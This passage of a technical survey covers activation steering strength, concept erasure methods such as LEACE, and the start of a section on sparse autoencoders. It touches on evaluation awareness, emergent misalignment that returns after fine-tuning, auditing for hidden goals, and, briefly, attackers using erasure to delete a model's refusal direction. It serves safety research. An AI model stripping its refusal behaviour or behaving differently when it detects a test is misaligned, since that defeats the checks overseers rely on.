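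### Why most tokens rise and then fall

With thousands of possible tokens instead of two, steering can make a word more likely at a moderate strength and less likely at a high one. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, derive this "bump" for a simplified model. Suppose that steering adds αM(z) to the logit of each token z, where M(z) is a constant that says how strongly the vector favours that token. If p(z) is the unsteered probability, the steered probability is

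p_α(z) = p(z)·e^(αM(z)) / Σ p(z′)·e^(αM(z′)),

with the sum over all tokens z′. Differentiating with respect to α gives

dp_α(z)/dα = p_α(z) · [M(z) − M̄(α)],

where M̄(α) is the average of M over all tokens, weighted by their steered probabilities. So a token gains probability while its M is above the average and loses probability while its M is below it. The average itself always rises with α, because its derivative is the variance of M, which is positive unless every token has the same M. As the average climbs from the lowest M to the highest, it overtakes one token after another, and each token's probability peaks at the moment of overtaking. Only tokens with the highest M keep rising for ever, and only those with the lowest M fall all the way.

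A small example shows the pattern. Suppose a vector for cruelty acts on the sentence "The manager was …", which has four possible continuations.

| α | "pleasant" (M = −1) | "busy" (M = 0) | "harsh" (M = 2) | "cruel" (M = 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 47.0% | 2.0% | 1.0% |
| 0.5 | 34.8% | 53.9% | 6.2% | 5.1% |
| 1 | 18.3% | 46.9% | 14.7% | 20.0% |
| 1.5 | 5.9% | 25.0% | 21.3% | 47.8% |
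| 2 | 1.2% | 8.3% | 19.3% | 71.2% |
| 3 | 0.0% | 0.5% | 9.0% | 90.4% |

"Busy" is unrelated to cruelty, but it becomes more likely at first because it gains some of the probability that "pleasant" loses. "Harsh" peaks near α = 1.6, while the total for the two cruel words keeps rising, from 3% to 99%. Tracking "harsh" alone would therefore wrongly suggest that the vector stops working at that peak. The table also shows one way strong steering ruins text. At α = 3 the model picks the same word nine times out of ten, and it would favor that word in most other sentences too.

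For a difference-of-means vector in the simplified model, M(z) is the average log-probability of z after texts with the concept, minus its average log-probability after texts without it. M is positive for words that belong to the target concept and zero or negative for all others, so as steering strength increases, the probability of every off-target word peaks before that of any target word. Taimeskhanov and colleagues infer that there is a "sweet spot" of strengths at which off-target words are already becoming less likely and the probability of the target words isn't yet concentrated on one or two of them. This range depends on the unsteered probabilities p(z), so it changes from prompt to prompt.

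These results rest on strong assumptions. The vocabulary splits into equal, non-overlapping groups of tokens, one per concept. Each prompt contains tokens from one group only, and the probability of a next token depends only on whether it shares the prompt's concept. The model stores one freely adjustable activation per prompt, turns it into logits with a single matrix, and reproduces the training data exactly. It has no later layers and no normalization. Taimeskhanov and colleagues acknowledge that the assumptions about concepts aren't realistic. But the bump requires only that a single matrix turns the activation into logits, because any vector added just before a linear output layer shifts each logit by a constant times α. The assumptions about concepts are needed for the claim that off-target words peak first.

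The same model gives a formula for how much steering damages ordinary text. Cross-entropy is the average of −ln(p) over the tokens that actually come next, so lower is better. Close to α = 0, steering increases it by ½·Var(M)·α², where the variance is averaged over prompts. In the four-word example, the increase is about 0.0025 at α = 0.1 and 0.011 at α = 0.2, roughly four times as much. The probability of the target words grows in proportion to α at first, while the damage grows with its square, so weak steering does little damage relative to its effect on the target words. The formula has no term proportional to α because a perfectly trained model is already at the minimum of the cross-entropy, so a step in any direction makes it worse.

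Taimeskhanov and colleagues then looked for these curves in eleven real models, from a one-layer network with 9 million parameters to Llama 2, Mistral and Qwen 3 models with 7 or 8 billion. They built vectors for 12 concepts, including evil, joy, lying and sycophancy. They plotted the probabilities of the eight most likely tokens at a very large strength (α = 200). As the strength increased, most of these probabilities rose and then fell, while a few kept rising. For evil, the tokens included "destruction", "murderous" and "deadly". In every model, the cross-entropy on a million tokens of web text followed a U-shaped curve around zero strength. The theory doesn't predict where a real model's peaks lie, so these tests check only the shapes of the curves.

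The predicted S-curve for the whole concept held less well, and the paper's appendix describes it as "more often true than false". In some models the most likely token at high strengths was a punctuation mark, so the text degenerated before the concept dominated. Concepts such as lying gave messier curves than joy did, and steering at early layers favoured tokens less related to the concept. The theory requires the tokens that dominate at high strengths to be the ones with the most extreme M. This generally wasn't the case at the middle layers, where the researchers usually steered, but it was at the final layer, which fits a theory that doesn't include the layers after the steered one.

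The measurement caused one of the odd curves. When the researchers steered Gemma 3 1B towards evil, the share of responses judged evil rose, dipped and rose again. The early rise consisted of responses with words such as "cold" and "sad", which the judge, a language model, had counted as evil. Giving the judge a stricter prompt with examples of near misses removed most of this false rise. The researchers' standard judge also accepted any word linked to the concept, even in a sentence that made no sense, so some of the responses may be gibberish even when a curve reaches 100%.

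### Normalization limits the effect of a large push

A transformer layer takes as input a copy of the residual stream that a step such as RMSNorm has rescaled to a roughly fixed length. The output layer also normalizes its input. So the later computation depends on what share of an activation points along the steering vector, and this share can't exceed 100%.

Suppose an activation has length 100, and the engineer adds α times a vector of length 1 at right angles to it. The new length is √(100² + α²). After normalization to length 1, the component along the added vector is α/√(100² + α²), and the component along the original activation is 100/√(100² + α²).

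| α | Component along the steering vector | Component along the original activation |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.447 | 0.894 |
| 100 | 0.707 | 0.707 |
| 200 | 0.894 | 0.447 |
| 400 | 0.970 | 0.243 |

Doubling the steering strength from 200 to 400 increases the steering component by less than a tenth, but nearly halves what remains of the original activation, which holds everything the model has worked out about the prompt. Beyond some point, extra strength therefore reduces fluency and adds little of the intended behaviour.

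The same arithmetic gives the limit for very large α. The residual stream carries αs all the way to the output. Later layers add their own contributions, but these stay bounded because the layers' inputs are normalized. For large enough α, the steering vector outweighs everything else, and the output is what the output layer produces from the vector alone. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove this for standard transformers. The next-token prediction then no longer depends on the prompt, so the damage to ordinary text stops growing. In their experiments, the cross-entropy did level off at large strengths in both directions, which is good evidence that normalization causes this plateau in real models.

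Steering strengths from different papers are hard to compare without knowing the lengths of the steering vectors and the activations. In Braun's experiments, a strength of 1 meant the full distance between two class means. Bigelow and colleagues used strengths up to 3, and Taimeskhanov and colleagues used strengths up to 200, or 2,000 when they normalized the vectors first.

Even within one model, a fixed α pushes different tokens by different amounts. If one token's activation has length 50 and another's has length 200, adding a vector of length 100 at right angles to each gives steering components of 0.894 and 0.447. The size of this effect depends on how much activation lengths vary, which differs between models. Dalili, Narayanan and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering*, measured activation lengths at the last prompt token in four models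 and found a standard deviation of only 2.5% to 7.3% of the mean within a layer. Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, found similarly concentrated lengths in the middle and later layers of Llama and Qwen models, except that the first token of a prompt had an unusual length. They found much larger variation in Gemma, which they attribute to an extra normalization step in its layers.

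### Angle and length do different jobs

Adding a vector changes both the direction of an activation and its length, and Aparin and Gaintseva tried to separate the two. They steered seven models with 1 to 70 billion parameters at a layer three quarters of the way through, using difference-of-means vectors for truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity. They first trained linear probes on the raw activations, on activations rescaled to length 1, and on the length alone. The probes on rescaled activations did almost as well as those on raw activations, and the probes on length alone did little better than chance, so the information about these concepts is in the direction.

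They then set a target cosine similarity, γ, between each steered activation and the steering vector, and compared two ways of reaching it. Spherical steering rotates the activation to the target and keeps its length. Matched addition adds whatever multiple of the vector reaches the target and lets the length grow. For an activation that starts at right angles to the vector, matched addition increases the length by a factor of 1/√(1 − γ²), which is 1.05 at γ = 0.3 and 1.40 at γ = 0.7. Both methods produce the same direction, so any difference in behaviour comes from the difference in length.

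At high γ, spherical steering damaged the models much more. It raised their perplexity (e to the power of the cross-entropy) on Wikipedia text and lowered their scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. In another experiment, the researchers rotated the activation to γ = 0.7 and then multiplied its length by β. Raising β from 1 to 1.2 reduced perplexity by a factor of about 1.8, but changed the measures of truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity by at most about 2.5 percentage points.

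Aparin and Gaintseva suggest, without testing it, that a longer activation leaves more room for information other than the concept. This is puzzling because the next layer normalizes its input, and so receives the same vector whatever β is. The activation's length can matter only when the layer adds its output back to the residual stream. That output has its ordinary size, so it changes a longer activation proportionally less. Another explanation is therefore that the later layers respond badly to a heavily steered activation, and that a longer activation reduces the effect of their response. Scaling down the later layers' outputs without changing the activation's length would help to decide between the two explanations.

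Preserving the length isn't always worse than increasing it. When the researchers used ordinary addition with one α for all tokens, rescaling the result to the original length made little difference. The best value of β at γ = 0.7 was the largest they tried, so the optimum may be higher. They steered only one layer per model and tested no concept as complex as deception. Still, the result is a good reason to choose how far to turn the activation separately from how long to make it, especially for strong steering.

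### What later layers do to a large push

Many units in a transformer's layers pass a signal only above a threshold. Suppose a ReLU unit has an input of −3 and steering with strength α adds α to that input. The unit outputs zero until α = 3, and then its output rises linearly. If another unit has an input of 2 and steering subtracts α from it, its output falls until α = 2 and then stays at zero. In a network with many such units, the effect of steering can change slope wherever a unit switches on or off, so the slope near α = 0 may be a poor predictor of the slope at α = 5.

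Later layers can also make the effect nonlinear by multiplying two parts of an activation. In the product code, h = (c, yc), and the concept is the product of the coordinates. If the steering vector is (1, 1) with strength α, the steered product for a harmless text (y = −1) is (c + α)(−c + α) = α² − 1 in both contexts (c = ±1). Small strengths do almost nothing, the sign of α makes no difference, and a strength of 2 raises the product from −1 to 3. For a harmful text with c = −1, the product is (α − 1)², which falls to zero at α = 1 and returns to its original value at α = 2. Testing negative strengths as well as positive ones can reveal this pattern. If α and −α change the behaviour in the same direction at strengths that leave the text fluent, the vector isn't acting as a linear direction for the concept.

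There is little direct evidence about gating in language models. Sinii and colleagues show that a vector's effect can pass through these nonlinear units. They trained a vector at the second-to-last layer of each of two models, then added it at different points inside the final layer. When it bypassed attention (the part of the layer that moves information between tokens) and entered only the multilayer perceptron (the part with the gating units), it kept more than half of its benefit in Qwen2.5-Math-7B and about 70% in Llama 3.1 8B. It was less effective when it bypassed the whole layer. They also tracked how a vector from one layer changes the activations at later layers. One layer later, the change was nearly the same for every token, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to the average change. After that it varied more between tokens, though the similarity stayed above 0.3, so later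 layers alter the change differently for each token. However, they used each vector at its trained strength, so their experiments don't show how gating changes the effect as α grows.

The abrupt switches between weekdays that Gupta and colleagues found are closer to a test. They steered along a circle rather than a straight line, but a threshold in a later layer would produce the same pattern along a line.

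A large push can also move activations outside the range that the later layers received in training. If an activation of length 100 with 4,096 coordinates were spread evenly over all directions, it would have a component of about 1.6 along each, so adding 50 along one direction would be about 32 times the usual amount. Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, and a difference of means probably lies along one of the more variable directions, so the true ratio is likely to be smaller. Even so, a push that is moderate relative to the activation's length can be extreme relative to the normal variation along the steering vector.

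Several researchers attribute the failure of strong steering to activations unlike those the model normally produces. Bigelow and colleagues found that the sigmoid breaks down at larger strengths, and suggest that the concept may be linear only within part of the activation space. Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, cite three earlier papers for the claim that strong interventions leave the natural distribution of activations and degrade the text. But normalization and competition between tokens also degrade text at high strengths, and none of these experiments separates the causes. A test could compare two pushes that produce the same angle and length, one towards a region where real activations occur and one towards an empty region. If the model stays fluent only in the first case, the unfamiliar activations are causing the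 degradation.

### How to set the strength

No formula gives the right α in advance, so an engineer has to measure it. The causes above suggest how to arrange the measurements.

1. Express the strength relative to the activations. Measure the typical length r of the activations at the chosen layer, leaving out the first token, and set α so that the push αs has a length of 0.05r, 0.1r, 0.2r, 0.4r, 0.8r and 1.6r. At right angles to the activation, these give steering components of about 0.05, 0.10, 0.20, 0.37, 0.62 and 0.85 after normalization, which covers the range from almost no effect to heavy damage. In a model with widely varying lengths, such as Gemma, set the strength separately for each token, as Xenos and colleagues do. Run the same sweep with negative strengths and, as a control, with a random vector of the same length.

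2. Measure the behaviour and the quality of the text on the same responses. Xenos and colleagues count a steering effect on personality traits and emotions only at strengths where fluency and adherence to the prompt both score above 85 out of 100. On AxBench, a benchmark for steering, they use the harmonic mean of scores for the concept, instruction-following and fluency, each from 0 to 2. This mean is zero if any one of the scores is zero, so gibberish full of the right words earns nothing. An ordinary average would give it credit. The judge needs examples of near misses, and for rare behaviours the engineer should compare log-odds as well as counts.

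3. Fix the working range before choosing a point in it. Taimeskhanov and colleagues recommend finding the largest strength before the output clearly degenerates, for example because a few tokens take nearly all the probability or unrelated prompts get the same continuation. Below that limit, they choose the strength that shows the concept most, subject to a cap on the increase in cross-entropy. A point on the flat upper part of the S-curve is also safer than one on the steep part. In the example that starts at 1%, a prompt whose log-odds are lower by 1 would reach 17% instead of 36% at α = 2, but 92% instead of 97% at α = 4. If fluency gives out before the curve flattens, the vector is too weak or too impure to be reliable, and a better vector will help more than a better α.

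4. Look at individual prompts as well as the average. In Braun's experiments steering moved about a third of the questions the wrong way, and a higher α pushes such inputs further in the wrong direction. If the text is still fluent and the average behaviour levels off at 67%, a third of the inputs may be going the wrong way. In the mixed code with q = 0.8, where a tenth of inputs move the wrong way, the curve would level off at about 90%. Normalization and competition between tokens can also flatten the curve early, so the engineer has to check the sign of the change for each prompt to identify the cause.

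5. Repeat the sweep for each layer and each type of prompt, and report the results on prompts that played no part in choosing α. Bigelow and colleagues found that steering typically works at one layer or a few and has no clear effect at the others. Long conversations need their own sweep because earlier examples shift the starting log-odds. Ordinary tasks need one too, since Dalili and colleagues found that several strong steering methods improved scores on TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness, but substantially lowered scores on MMLU and on school maths problems.

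The strength can also adapt to the input. Dalili and colleagues multiply it by 1/(1 + e^(2κx)), where x is the cosine similarity between the activation and the difference of means, and κ sets how sharply the strength changes with x. With κ = 5, an activation at x = −0.2 gets 88% of the full strength and one at x = 0.2 gets 12%, so the method steers most strongly where the behaviour is missing. A second factor weakens the steering, or switches it off, on prompts unlike the examples used to compute the vector. They report better results than earlier methods in nearly all their tests, with little loss on unrelated tasks. Their method also changes the direction of steering for each input, so the improvement isn't due to the adaptive strength alone. The first factor depends on linear representations as much as an ordinary steering vector does, because it uses the difference of means.

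## Erasing a concept from activations

Concept erasure edits a model's activations so that a chosen class of classifiers can no longer detect a concept in them. It depends on the removal claim, that a small subspace carries the concept. A steering vector shifts every activation by the same amount, whereas an eraser shifts each activation by the amount needed to bring them all to the same level of the concept.

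### What erasure is for

Erasing a concept from a model's activations should stop the model from using it, without any retraining, because a model can't base its output on information that its activations don't contain. *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023), which introduced the erasure method of that name, starts from this argument. The argument requires removing all information about the concept, but most erasers remove only what a linear classifier can find.

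An evaluator could use erasure in safety testing by removing the difference between test prompts and deployment prompts, then checking whether the model's behaviour changes. Hua and colleagues instead steered a model towards "deployed". Erasure would move both kinds of prompt to their common average, so the model might still treat an ambiguous prompt as a test. Steering is therefore probably the better tool here, though it requires tuning a strength and erasure does not.

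Erasure can also stop a model from relying on an attribute that it shouldn't use, such as gender in a model that screens job applications. A third use is to block unwanted generalization, by erasing a concept while the model is being fine-tuned so that it doesn't learn to rely on it. (Attackers can use the same operation to delete a model's refusal direction.)

### Projection, INLP and LEACE

The simplest erasure method projects out one direction. For a unit vector v, it replaces each activation h with h − (v·h)v, which sets the component along v to zero. The result depends heavily on the choice of v, even when the concept's encoding is perfectly linear.

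Let y = ±1 be the concept, u = ±1 a fact independent of y, and h = (y + u, u) the activation. The difference of means is (2, 0). The best linear probe has weights (1, −1), because subtracting the second coordinate from the first leaves y.

| Method | Activation afterwards | What is left of y | What is left of u | Mean squared change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project out the probe's direction | (u + y/2, u + y/2) | A linear probe has an AUROC of 0.75 | All of it, mixed with y | 0.5 |
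| Project out the difference of means | (0, u) | Nothing | One coordinate of two | 2 |
| Two rounds of INLP | (0, 0) | Nothing | Nothing | 3 |
| LEACE | (u, u) | Nothing | All of it | 1 |

Projecting out a probe's direction removes what that probe reads but leaves the concept readable to a new probe. Goodfire's *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* proves that an edit along one direction removes all linearly readable information only if that direction is the difference of means. After the researchers projected out the probe's direction in a small network trained on artificial data, a new linear probe still recovered the concept perfectly, and the network's task accuracy stayed at 0.79.

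Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) is an older response to this problem. It fits a linear classifier, projects out the directions the classifier uses, fits another classifier to what remains, and repeats until no classifier works. In the example, the first round removes (1, −1) and the second removes the only direction left, so u disappears along with y. The same problem occurred when Belrose and colleagues used INLP to remove part-of-speech information (18 tags, such as noun and verb) from BERT, an early language model from Google. After 20 rounds, INLP had deleted 360 dimensions, and a classifier could still predict the tags more accurately than by always guessing the most common one. LEACE needed to delete only 17 dimensions.

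LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) uses the difference of means and the probe together. For a concept with two classes, let d = μ₊ − μ₋, let μ be the average of all activations, let Σ be their covariance matrix, and let g = Σ⁻¹d, which is the direction of the least-squares probe. Then

r(h) = h − [g·(h − μ) / g·d] d.

The fraction is the probe's estimate of how much of the concept the activation contains, and LEACE subtracts that amount along d. In the example, the fraction equals y/2, so LEACE subtracts (y, 0) and leaves u unchanged. Projecting out the difference of means subtracts the whole first coordinate, including the part that comes from u.

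With more than two classes, the formula is

r(h) = h − W⁺PW(h − μ).

Here W is the whitening matrix Σ^(−1/2), which rescales the activations so that they vary equally in all directions. P projects onto the directions that separate the class means after whitening, and W⁺ undoes the whitening. Belrose and colleagues prove that, of all the edits that remove the linear information using a matrix multiplication and a shift, LEACE changes the activations least in mean squared distance, whichever inner product defines the distance. *MidSteer* (2026) adds that projecting out the difference of means is the same as LEACE when the activations have zero mean and equal variance in every direction. Real activations are far from this, so the whitening in LEACE is worth computing.

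### The equal-means theorem

Belrose and colleagues prove that every class has the same mean activation if and only if no linear classifier can achieve a lower loss than a constant predictor, which gives every input the same score. The loss can be any function that is convex in the score, such as cross-entropy or squared error.

One half of the proof shows that if all classes have the same mean, no linear classifier can achieve a lower average convex loss than a constant predictor. A linear classifier's average score over a class equals its score at the class mean. By Jensen's inequality, its average loss over the class is at least the loss at that score. When the class means coincide, a constant predictor that always outputs the score at the shared mean therefore does at least as well as the classifier.

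Equal means are not only sufficient but also necessary to prevent every linear classifier from beating the best constant predictor. Suppose a share π of the texts contain the concept, and let μ₊ and μ₋ be the mean activations of texts with and without it. At the best constant predictor under cross-entropy, the gradient of the loss with respect to the probe's weights is π(1 − π)(μ₋ − μ₊). If the means differ, a small step of the weights in the direction μ₊ − μ₋ lowers the loss, so some linear classifier beats the constant.

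The theorem doesn't cover accuracy or AUROC, because neither is a convex loss. An off-centre line gets 75% accuracy on the product code even though the class means are equal. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) makes the same point about AUROC. Suppose a score is always 0 for harmless texts, and is 1 for three quarters of harmful texts and −3 for the rest. Both means are 0, but the AUROC is 0.75. An AUROC somewhat above 0.5 after LEACE therefore doesn't necessarily mean the software is broken.

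### Erasure works best before a linear output

A linear guarantee is nearly enough when everything after the eraser is linear. The Goodfire researchers tested this on chest X-rays. Doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest drain, so a classifier can learn to detect the drain instead of the disease. In the training images, the drain predicted the disease perfectly. A linear classifier on top of a frozen image model, trained on these images, was 33.3% accurate on its worst group (such as patients with the disease but no drain), compared with 56.0% when trained on balanced data. Erasing the drain direction closed most of this gap.

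Belrose and colleagues ran BERT on short biographies labelled with the person's gender and profession, applied LEACE to the last layer, and trained a classifier to predict the profession. For each profession, they measured the gap between the share of women and the share of men whose profession the classifier predicted correctly, and combined these gaps into one figure.

| | Accuracy on profession | Gap between women and men |
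|---|---|---|
| No erasure | 79.3% | 0.198 |
| LEACE | 77.3% | 0.084 |
| LEACE, then a refitted classifier | 78.1% | 0.158 |

Erasure lowered accuracy by 2 points and more than halved the gap, but refitting the classifier reversed about two thirds of the reduction in the gap. This is consistent with the theorem for two reasons. First, LEACE makes the average activations of women and men equal over all biographies, but the gap compares women and men within one profession, where their averages can still differ. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* calls this problem conditional leakage, and instead requires equal means within each value of the task label. Second, choosing the highest-scoring of 28 professions is not a linear operation.

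A classifier that someone will retrain on erased activations therefore needs a fresh check for bias afterwards.

### Measuring what a model depends on

An engineer can also erase a concept to find out whether a model uses it. For this purpose, Belrose and colleagues developed concept scrubbing, which applies LEACE at every layer. They fit an eraser on the first layer's input, apply it, pass the edited activations to the next layer, and do the same there, through to the last layer. They fit the erasers in sequence because an edit at one layer changes the activations at all later ones, so erasers fitted on the unedited model could miss part of the concept.

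"LEACE: Perfect linear concept erasure in closed form" tests erasure by removing part-of-speech information from seven language models and measuring how well each predicts text, in bits per byte (lower is better). For LLaMA 7B, the loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73. Erasing a random subspace with the same number of dimensions left it at 0.69, so the increase came from the specific directions erased. An older linear eraser that ignores correlations between coordinates raised the loss to 3.24, which is worse than a baseline that knows only how common each token is (2.90). Both erasers remove the linear part-of-speech information, so the older one must also have removed a lot of other information.

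If an evaluator erases a model's awareness of being tested and the model starts to misbehave, the cause could be the missing concept or general damage to the model. A random-subspace control and a second eraser that makes a smaller edit help to separate the two. The choice of eraser also matters. In the single-layer results on BERT, INLP had its largest effect at layer 6 and LEACE at layer 11, so the two methods would lead a researcher to different conclusions about where the model uses the concept.

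### What survives LEACE

In the product code, h = (c, yc), the class means are already equal, so the vector d in the formula is zero and LEACE leaves every activation unchanged. The theorem still holds, because no linear classifier could beat a constant predictor before or after LEACE, but a quadratic probe still recovers the concept perfectly.

As with steering, an estimate from a finite sample would give a small nonzero d. The length of d cancels in the LEACE formula, so the eraser deletes this direction as thoroughly as it would a real concept direction. Deleting one direction from a space with thousands of dimensions does little damage and leaves the concept almost intact. The eraser looks normal, and a linear probe performs at chance, which appears to confirm that the eraser works.

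Knowing the context would solve the problem, as it does for steering. Within each context, the difference of means lies along the second coordinate, so projecting out that coordinate removes the concept completely. This is the same remedy as making the means equal within each profession, and it needs labels for both the context and the concept.

LEACE can leave a concept recoverable even when the network doesn't use an unusual code. Suppose a layer receives two separate linear coordinates, y, which is 1 for harmful texts and −1 for harmless ones, and c, another feature that is 1 or −1. The layer has two ReLU units, p = ReLU(y + c) and q = ReLU(y − c). Harmful texts give (p, q) = (2, 0) or (0, 2), and harmless ones give (0, 0). The class means differ, so a linear probe works on (p, q). LEACE then moves the harmful texts to (1.5, −0.5) and (−0.5, 1.5), and the harmless ones to (0.5, 0.5). Both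 class means are now (0.5, 0.5), as the theorem requires, but p − q is still ±2 for harmful texts and 0 for harmless ones. The next layer can make the concept linearly readable again by computing ReLU(p − q) and ReLU(q − p), which sum to 2 for harmful texts and 0 for harmless ones.

The Goodfire researchers derive a general version of this. When a ReLU unit adds a concept value b to some other feature a, the part of its output that changes sign with b is

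½ [b + ab / max(|a|, |b|)].

The first term is a linear code for b and the second is a product code. A linear eraser removes the first but not the second, which is uncorrelated with b if a and b are independent and symmetric around zero. In a small, untrained network with random weights, a linear probe could not recover the concept after erasure, but a nonlinear probe recovered it with an R² of 0.94 to 0.95. So the remaining code can exist without the network having learned to get around the eraser.

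### The bird experiment

The best evidence that this happens in a real network is the earlier example of second-order encoding, an image classifier in which a nonlinear probe could still read the background. The Goodfire researchers trained DINOv2, the predecessor of DINOv3, to tell landbirds from waterbirds. In all 2,066 training images, the background (land or water) matched the type of bird, so the model could fit the labels by classifying backgrounds instead. The researchers applied LEACE to the background at layer 9 and trained the whole network.

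At that layer, the original probe for the background had an AUROC of 0.44 and a refitted linear probe 0.59, while nonlinear probes stayed above 0.98. Both linear scores are compatible with equal class means, for the reason given above. The activations for land and water had the same mean but were spread in different directions, and a nonlinear probe given only the two main axes of variation still reached an AUROC of 0.842.

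The ReLU example explains why the linear probes worked again within two layers. Any later nonlinear layer can turn a difference in spread into a difference in averages, and the layers after it can then use the concept as if it had never been erased. The experiment shows that the spread of the activations contains information about the concept, but it doesn't prove that DINOv2 uses exactly the product in the formula.

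Erasure also changed behaviour less effectively than penalties that discourage the classifier from using the background. Applied at the same layer, the penalties gave worst-group accuracies of 85.9% to 93.8%, and all the erasers did worse. When the researchers instead froze the network and erased the background from its final output, LEACE, INLP and simple projection did about as well as the penalties, which scored above 94%. The difference fits the idea that the number of nonlinear layers after the eraser matters, although freezing the network also kept it from adapting.

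An engineer who erases a concept at a middle layer should fit a nonlinear probe on the erased activations and linear probes at the next few layers. Concept scrubbing deletes the linear code each time a layer restores it, but the units inside a layer could still read a concept encoded as a product of features and use it before the next eraser applies. Belrose and colleagues say that scrubbing needs tests on much narrower concepts than part of speech.

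### Erasing only during fine-tuning

Concept ablation fine-tuning, which Casademunt and colleagues proposed in 2025, uses erasure to control what a model learns. The engineer finds directions for concepts that shouldn't influence training, projects them out of the activations at every training step, and stops doing so when training ends.

A linear output layer shows why this might work. If the output is w·h and the projection removes the direction v from h, the component of w along v has no effect on the loss, so it gets no gradient and keeps its initial value, apart from any weight decay. When the engineer removes the projection, the output depends on v as much as it did before fine-tuning. This is good if the original model behaved well, but a model that already relied on the concept will continue to.

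In the linear case, projection also differs from the preventative steering of Chen and colleagues, which adds a fixed vector during training. If the output layer has a freely adjustable constant, that constant can absorb the shift, and the best w is the same as without steering. The constant can't offset projection in this way. In a deep network, however, projection blocks only the directions that the engineer found. If the unwanted concept has a product code, the difference of means is zero, so it gives the engineer no useful direction to project out, and fine-tuning can strengthen the concept through the later layers.

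*BLOCK-EM* (2026) tests this kind of control on emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow task also makes a model misbehave in unrelated areas. The method finds a small set of internal features that control the misbehaviour and, without deleting them, penalises the model for strengthening them during fine-tuning. Across six fine-tuning domains, this reduced emergent misalignment by up to 95% without lowering quality or performance on the intended task.

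But the misalignment came back after enough fine-tuning, and *BLOCK-EM* reports signs that the model was using other features or layers. Changes to the method restored only part of its effect. A developer who measures misalignment after a short run could therefore overestimate the protection, and should measure again after the full training run. The same concern applies to concept ablation because it also constrains a fixed set of directions.

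### Erasure against nonlinear readers

An eraser has to make the activations statistically independent of the concept to prevent every possible classifier from detecting it. Equal means across the concept's values are necessary for independence but not sufficient. Methods that aim for independence differ mainly in how they measure the remaining dependence.

Kernel methods compare activations through a similarity function (the kernel) that takes nonlinear relationships into account. Early versions protected against classifiers built on the same kernel, but Belrose and colleagues note that the protection didn't carry over well to other kernels. Obliviator, which Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) describe in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, uses a measure of dependence called HSIC. With a suitable kernel, HSIC is zero only if two variables are fully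 independent. Obliviator trains an encoder to minimise

HSIC(z, s) − HSIC(z, t),

where z is the erased representation, s is the concept to erase and t is the task label, which represents the information worth keeping. There is no formula for the solution, as there is for LEACE. Akbari and colleagues expect a single round of optimization to settle on a poor solution because the two terms conflict, so they erase in many small steps.

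Density-matching methods, such as LEOPARD by Saillenfest and Lemberger, reshape the activations to make their whole distribution the same for each value of the concept, whereas LEACE matches only the means. If the match were perfect, no classifier could use the activations to tell the concept's values apart. A trained eraser achieves only an approximate match, and the guarantee doesn't limit how much information about the concept remains in that case.

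Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, use an autoencoder. An encoder turns each activation x into a representation z = e(x), and a decoder rebuilds x from z and the concept label s. The training loss is the rebuilding error plus a multiple of HSIC(z, s). Because the decoder receives s directly, z doesn't need to contain the concept, but it has to contain everything else the decoder needs to rebuild x.

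Simai and colleagues prove that if the decoder rebuilds the activation x perfectly and the erased representation z is independent of the concept s, then z keeps as much information about x as any independent representation could. The proof assumes that x is a one-to-one function of the concept and some other content, and that the two are independent. They note that training may not reach these conditions, so the evidence for a real eraser is empirical. They erased gender from the same kind of biographies that Belrose and colleagues used, then trained new classifiers to try to recover it.

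| Language model | Gender accuracy after erasure | Profession accuracy, autoencoder | Profession accuracy, Obliviator |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | about 56% (chance) | about 74% | 56–61% |
| GPT-2 | about 58% | about 70% | 56–65% |
| DeepSeek-LLM-7B | about 57% | about 76% | 50–70% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | about 63% | about 81% | 66–74% |

The autoencoder preserves more profession accuracy than Obliviator in every case, although it never sees the profession labels and one version of Obliviator does. On Llama, a classifier could still guess gender well above chance, so the high profession accuracy there came with weaker erasure. On BERT, LEACE left 77–78% accuracy on profession. Compared with LEACE, protecting against nonlinear classifiers therefore seems to lower profession accuracy by about 3 or 4 more points with the autoencoder and 16 or more with Obliviator, though the experiments may differ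 in ways that affect this comparison.

The autoencoder is also harder to use for erasing a concept inside a running model. LEACE returns an ordinary activation that the next layer can process. The autoencoder's z is in a different space, so the engineer has to decode it with the same concept value, such as "not a test", for every input. Simai and colleagues found that reconstruction errors can accumulate when a model generates text this way. In their generation experiments, they kept the original activation and added only the difference between two decodings. This is a form of steering, which the erasure guarantee doesn't cover.

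### Limits on perfect erasure

Perfectly erasing a concept is trivial if nothing else has to be kept, since replacing every activation with the same vector removes all information. The limits on erasure concern how much other information a method can preserve.

The first limit is correlation in the data. Suppose that 90% of nurses in a dataset are women and 90% of surgeons are men, with equally many of each. Knowing a person's profession then lets you guess their gender with 90% accuracy, so no representation can identify the profession and be independent of gender. Simai and colleagues acknowledge this, and in simulations they found that a weak dependence between the concept and the other content does correspondingly little harm. Awareness of being tested could be a hard case, because test prompts often differ from real use in topic, format and style. Erasing everything that reveals a test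 might erase much of what the prompt is about.

A second limit is computational. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that no practical method can stop every nonlinear classifier from detecting a concept without destroying other information, unless someone knows in detail how the data arose. They suspect that erasing a concept is at least as hard as extracting it, and a network could in principle encode a concept cryptographically, like the triggers in Haralambiev's theorem. They offer no evidence that ordinary training produces this worst case.

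## Auditing a model with sparse dictionaries

Probes, steering vectors and erasers all start from a concept that someone has already named and collected examples of. An auditor who suspects that a model has a hidden goal may not be able to name the goal or give examples of it. Sparse dictionaries suit this problem better because they learn directions from ordinary activations without labels, and the auditor works out what the directions mean afterwards.

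### Training a sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that turns an activation h into a long list of strengths, most of them zero, and then rebuilds the activation from the list. The encoder computes the strength of latent i as

zᵢ = f(wᵢ·(h − b) + tᵢ),

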